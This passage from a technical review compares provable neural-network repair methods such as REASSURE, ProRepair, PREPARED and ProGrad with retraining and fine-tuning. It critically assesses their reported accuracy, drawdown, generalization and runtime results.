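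Their alternative, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network for each faulty linear region. In their example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should give outputs between 0 and 2, but gives 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9). Inside the linear region that contains this point, the patch subtracts half of each input from the output, which lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7. A second component equals 1 inside the region and drops quickly to zero outside it, so the correction fades out without a jump. The engineer can make the drop as steep as desired.

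The first objection doesn't apply to Tao and colleagues' 2023 method, because an ordinary ReLU network is continuous. To address the second, they measured the drawbacks of keeping repairs local by giving all three tools the same 100 foggy images of digits to repair.

| Network | Tool | Accuracy lost on clear digits | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 nodes wide | APRNN | 1.3% | 31.5% | 5 seconds |
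| | 2021 method | 2.1% | 23.3% | 187 seconds |
| | REASSURE | 0% | 0% | 490 seconds |
| 9 layers, 200 nodes wide | APRNN | 1.4% | 24.7% | 372 seconds |
| | 2021 method | 3.9% | 6.6% | 15 seconds |
| | REASSURE | 0% | 0% | 4.3 hours |

Because each REASSURE patch targets a single linear region, the repair left other inputs alone, as guaranteed, but it also corrected none of the other foggy digits. A patch does correct every input in its region, as Fu and Li say, but the regions are apparently too small to include any other foggy digits.

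Patches are also large. Each adds 164,851 parameters to the smaller network, which originally has 89,610. After 500 patches, a network of 150,210 parameters had grown to 318 million and took a minute to classify one image. A polytope can contain far more than 500 linear regions, and REASSURE cannot list them. Tao and colleagues gave it a sample of 3,187 two-dimensional regions from the rotated 8s, and it did not finish within a day. The 2021 method repaired that sample in about an hour, but the repaired network still violated the full specification.

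Tao and colleagues also dispute that REASSURE is sound, which matters because the tool is meant to guarantee the result. They accept that it can always repair a single input, but when two inputs in one linear region have conflicting requirements, it returns a wrong network without a warning. It can also fail where two neighbouring regions have different requirements, because the patches interfere along the border.

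Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects*, raise other objections to the 2021 and 2023 methods. They argue that holding every node to one pattern across a region rules out many possible repairs, and that listing all patterns or all corners takes exponential time. They say APRNN's 16-dimensional case needs over a billion coefficients and 200 gigabytes of memory. They also argue that these methods can edit only the last few layers and must therefore change those layers so much that accuracy suffers.

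Their own tool, ProRepair, edits the early layers, which extract features from the input. It finds a box of feature values that the later layers already map to the right answer, then adjusts the early layers to move the faulty inputs' features towards that box. A verifier checks the result. If the check fails, ProRepair splits the input region in two and continues with the parts. Because the guarantee comes from the verifier, the network does not have to be linear inside the region. Ma and colleagues report that ProRepair fixed all 36 safety violations they tried, compared with 8 for the best earlier method, and handled regions with 18 times as many dimensions.

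The first two objections are fair criticisms of APRNN, whose developers had said that full image boxes were infeasible. But PREPARED had stopped relying on fixed patterns and corners a year earlier, and Ma and colleagues leave it out of their table of existing methods. Their figures therefore show that ProRepair improves on the 2023 state of the art, but not how it compares with PREPARED, Thakur's most recent method for regions.

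The objection about late layers is partly wrong, because the 2021 method can edit any layer. In SqueezeNet, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that repairing earlier layers reduced accuracy more, so they recommended editing later ones. Ma and colleagues expect the opposite with their own editing method. The objection applies more strongly to PREPARED, whose image results came from editing only the last layer.

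## Provable repair compared with retraining and fine-tuning

Thakur and his co-authors argue that more training is often the wrong way to fix a fault in a trained network, although most engineers would try it. Their general reasoning is more convincing than some of their experiments.

Retraining means starting again with the original training data plus the faulty inputs and their correct labels. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that this is slow, since SqueezeNet takes days or weeks to train even on modern hardware. The original data may also be unavailable because it consists of medical records or trade secrets, was lost, or had to be deleted under privacy rules. The new network can differ from the old one in arbitrary ways, so it may contain new faults. Tao and colleagues add that it may also repeat the old ones, because including a picture in the training set doesn't guarantee that the network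 will classify it correctly.

Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and continues gradient descent on a small set of new examples. It takes less computation than retraining and does not need the old data, but the network may lose some of what it learned before because the new examples do little to preserve it. The result depends heavily on hyperparameters, which are settings the engineer chooses in advance, such as the learning rate (the size of each step). A failed run does not prove that no repair exists, so the engineer may have to try many settings.

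From these complaints Sotoudeh and Thakur derive four requirements for a repair method:

- **Efficacy:** the new network is correct on every input in the repair set.
- **Generalization:** it is also correct on similar inputs.
- **Locality:** it behaves as before on dissimilar inputs.
- **Efficiency:** the method is fast enough to use.

The 2023 paper keeps the rest of the list but replaces locality with low drawdown, which is easier to satisfy. A repair that breaks five correct answers and fixes five wrong ones has no drawdown, although it changes the network's behavior on ten inputs.

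The theorems in both papers cover only efficacy and polynomial running time. The evidence for generalization, drawdown and actual running time is experimental.

### The three experiments of 2021

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared repair with two kinds of fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning adjusts all the weights until the network gets the whole repair set right. Modified fine-tuning changes one layer, penalizes large changes, holds back a quarter of the repair set and stops when accuracy on that quarter begins to fall. It causes little forgetting, but it did not get the whole repair set right in any of the three experiments.

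The first experiment used a version of SqueezeNet cut down to nine kinds of image, on which it was 93.6% accurate. The repair set was 752 photographs of a kind that image networks commonly get wrong, and SqueezeNet classified 18.6% of them correctly. Repairing the best layer took 8.5 minutes and fixed all the errors, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Plain fine-tuning also fixed all the errors, but it took 1.4 hours and lowered accuracy by 15.4 points with one setting, and took 2.6 hours and lowered it by 13.4 points with the other. Modified fine-tuning didn't lower accuracy, but the network still classified only 18% to 19% of the 752 photographs correctly.

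The 8.5-minute figure applies only if the engineer already knows which layer to repair. Among the seven layers that worked, the worst repair lowered accuracy by 58.8 points, far more than fine-tuning did, and was also the quickest to compute. Trying every layer took 4 hours and 10 minutes in sequence, or 1 hour and 26 minutes in parallel. The choice of layer is effectively a hyperparameter, though Sotoudeh and Thakur describe their method as having none. Their advice to favour later layers shortens the search, and fine-tuning also requires a hyperparameter search, which they did by hand and left out of the timings. They also ran everything on ordinary processors, whereas engineers normally run gradient descent on graphics chips, so the fine-tuning times are a poor guide to current practice. The difference in forgetting is better evidence, although they chose the best layer using the same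 500 or so photographs on which they reported its score.

The second experiment, on foggy digits, is less favourable to repair. Fine-tuning cannot train on a whole line from a clear image to its foggy version, so it used random samples from the lines, as many as the repair had key points. The network began with 96.5% accuracy on clear digits and 19.5% on a separate set of 10,000 foggy ones.

| Lines | Method | Accuracy lost on clear digits (points) | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits (points) | Time |
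|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Repair of layer 2 | 1.3 | 30.7 | 115 seconds |
| | Repair of layer 3 | 5.7 | 32.1 | 2 seconds |
| | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 56.0 | 4.2 | under 1 second |
| | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 8.3 | 27.5 | under 1 second |
| 100 | Repair of layer 2 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 656 seconds |
| | Repair of layer 3 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 seconds |
| | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 seconds |
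| | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 seconds |

The table supports the complaint about hyperparameters. With 50 lines, the network had lost 85 points on clear digits after half an hour at the higher learning rate. But an engineer with some test images would notice this and try the lower rate, which takes seconds.

Sotoudeh and Thakur write that fine-tuning sometimes generalized slightly better but had higher drawdown. With 100 lines, the better fine-tuning setting lost 0.8 points more than the repair of layer 2, but it gained 17 points more on foggy digits, which is more than a slight improvement. It beat the repair of layer 3 on both measures with 25, 50 and 100 lines. Both repairs beat fine-tuning on both measures only with ten lines. Repair therefore looks most useful to somebody who has found a handful of failures and cannot easily collect more.

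Provable repair also comes with a guarantee for every point on the lines, which fine-tuning lacks. However, an engineer could often get that guarantee by checking the fine-tuned network afterwards. The tool took one second to find the linear regions on all 100 lines, and the engineer would then only have to test the ends of each piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur report no such check, so we don't know whether the better fine-tuned network would have passed. When the specification covers a finite list of inputs, running the network on each one is enough. The fine-tuned SqueezeNet that labels all 752 photographs correctly meets its specification just as surely as the repaired one. In such cases, the linear program's advantage is that it can prove that a chosen layer has no repair.

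Thakur's group has since made fine-tuning part of its own method. *REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of the group's 2024 tool for vision transformers, all of which change only the last layer. One solves a linear program. Another fine-tunes the layer until the model gets the whole repair set right. The third fine-tunes for one pass through the data, then uses the linear program to fix the remaining errors.

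On the aircraft network, repair preserved correct behaviour better than fine-tuning did. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly. The repaired network got all of them right, and the fine-tuned one got 650 wrong. Fine-tuning also failed on its own repair set, where the number of wrong answers rose from 3 to 181. They stopped fine-tuning after 78 minutes, while the repair took 21 seconds.

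A weakness of this comparison is that the fine-tuning data contained almost no examples of the fault. Fine-tuning used more than 150,000 random samples from the slices instead of the key points, and the original network was wrong on only three of those samples. Fine-tuning on the key points, or on known violations, would have been a stronger baseline.

Fine-tuning left fewer of the 5,466 separate violations uncorrected than repair did, 216 against 290. Modified fine-tuning of either of the last two layers corrected all 5,466 within three seconds, with a drawdown below 1%, although it still got between 10 and 50 of its repair samples wrong. For a collision-avoidance system, it may well matter more that repair introduced no errors on previously correct inputs. But one can't conclude from these figures that gradient descent is useless for this task.

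### The missing comparison with full retraining

None of these baselines retrains a network from scratch. The 2023 paper argues again against both retraining and fine-tuning, but its experiments compare the new tool only with other repair tools and with stored tables of answers. The claims that retraining is slow and needs the old data hardly require an experiment, but one is needed to show whether retraining introduces more new faults than repair does. Testing this on the foggy-digit network would have taken little compute, since the network has only 88,010 parameters, and anyone can download its training data.

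Independent evidence suggests that retraining is a stronger alternative to provable repair than the argument implies. You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, tested 16 methods under the same conditions. Those that retrain or fine-tune a network on better-chosen data corrected the most errors and raised accuracy the most. You and colleagues also measured robustness, fairness and backward compatibility, meaning how often the fixed network is wrong where the old one was right. This last measure shows losses that drawdown can miss when gains elsewhere offset them. No method fixed errors best while also preserving all these properties.

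Their study lists Thakur's 2021 and 2023 tools but tests neither, so it doesn't settle the matter for his methods. The two methods it tested from the same category were REASSURE, whose patches correct almost nothing beyond the repaired inputs, and Refaeli and Katz's tool, which You and colleagues limited to one part of each network because of its computational demands. An engineer who has lost the training data also cannot use a method that depends on it. Ishimoto and colleagues treat retraining and repair as complementary. In their view, retraining improves a network overall when there is enough time and data, and repair makes a controlled correction when there isn't. That seems fairer than describing repair as a replacement for retraining.

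### Tests on larger networks

In their 2025 experiments with ProGrad, Tao and Thakur edited image-recognition networks to meet limits on their Grad-CAM heat maps, which ordinary fine-tuning does not aim to do. Grad-CAM uses gradients to show which parts of a picture influenced the label. The experiments used two networks, ResNet152 and ResNet50, and pictures that a network misclassified after random noise was added. For each noisy picture, the edited network had to produce nearly the same heat map as the original network had produced for the clean one. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could differ by at most 0.01 in a test with 100 pictures and 0.05 in a test with 1,000.

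ProGrad met the constraint at every pixel in all four tests and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points. It took under half an hour for 100 pictures and nearly four hours for 1,000. Three fine-tuning methods met the constraint at 5% to 7% of pixels in the stricter tests and 24% to 34% in the looser ones, about the same as the unedited networks. Other researchers had developed these methods to preserve heat maps while compressing a network. They often made the maps more alike, but not enough to meet such narrow limits.

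The language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Tao and Thakur chose sentences that the small model got wrong and a larger model of the same family got right. They required the small model to give each word roughly the same weight as the larger one did. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Neither is designed, in its standard form, to control the weight of individual words. Each cell gives the share of words that met the constraint, followed by the model's accuracy on separate sentences.

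| | Unedited | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | ProGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 sentences | 25.5%, 60.6% | 52.7%, 49.1% | 51.7%, 50.9% | 100%, 60.7% |
| Llama, 200 sentences | 38.2%, 60.6% | 67.1%, 50.9% | 65.9%, 50.9% | 100%, 59.6% |
| Qwen, 100 sentences | 26.6%, 85.9% | 29.5%, 89.2% | 32.2%, 50.9% | 100%, 88.2% |
| Qwen, 200 sentences | 35.7%, 85.9% | 37.8%, 51.0% | 37.7%, 50.9% | 100%, 88.1% |

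Five of the eight fine-tuned models scored exactly 50.92% accuracy and a sixth scored 49.08%. These two numbers add up to 100%, as they would if the five models called every sentence positive and the sixth called every sentence negative, or the reverse. Those six models had almost certainly stopped doing the task. Tao and Thakur tried a range of settings and reported the run that met the most constraints, whatever its accuracy. The table therefore shows the baselines' best constraint results from the settings tried, but a run with good accuracy could have been left out. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen on 100 sentences, the one baseline that clearly still worked, was a point more accurate than ProGrad but met barely more constraints than the unedited model.

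The experiments show that ProGrad can enforce gradient constraints where these methods could not, but they are poor evidence that it preserves accuracy better than competent fine-tuning would. Tao and Thakur say they give no error bars because ProGrad always returns the same result, but the results of fine-tuning can vary from run to run. They also could not release their code because of intellectual-property restrictions, which makes the comparison harder to repeat.

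### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the low drawdown of their repairs to the guarantee that the change in weights is the smallest possible. A minimal change plausibly tends to keep drawdown low, but N1 shows why it cannot guarantee this. Repairing N1 at the inputs 0.5 and 1.5 raised two weights by 0.6 and 1.133, which moved the outputs at those inputs by 0.3 and 0.8. For inputs above 1, the repair raises the output by 0.533 times the input. At 2, which the specification does not mention, the output moves by 1.07, more than at either repaired input. At 20 it would move by 10.7. A deep network can amplify a change in an early layer further in every later one, and even a small movement can change the label of an input close to a decision boundary. The SqueezeNet repairs with drawdowns of 5.3 and 58.8 points were both provably the smallest for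 their layers.

Tao and colleagues more carefully call the minimization "a proxy for minimizing drawdown". Their tool minimizes changes in both the network's weights and its outputs, but it counts the outputs only at the repaired inputs or corners. The proxy worked well on large ReLU networks. After they repaired 50 foggy photographs, ResNet152 lost 1.3 points on 50,000 ordinary photographs and gained 19 points on the same foggy scenes in thicker or thinner fog. VGG19 lost 0.02 points and gained 23. On a small digit network with GELU, the curved activation function used in most transformers, the same method repaired 100 foggy digits as guaranteed, but the network lost 42 points on clear digits and gained only 14 on other foggy ones.

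No theorem guarantees that the repair generalizes, either. After ProGrad edited ResNet152 to meet its constraint on 1,000 noisy pictures, Tao and Thakur tested the edited network on 4,000 similar pictures with other noise levels, using a looser limit of 0.1. It met that limit at 42% of pixels, compared with 33% before the edit and 36% for the best fine-tuning method. This is still far below the 100% it reached on the edit set.

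An engineer can guarantee that a repaired network will not forget particular inputs it already handles correctly by listing them in the specification and requiring the network to keep their labels. Sotoudeh and Thakur included some correct inputs in their repair sets. Each added input makes the linear program larger and more constrained, so it may have no solution, and the network can still forget inputs that are not listed.
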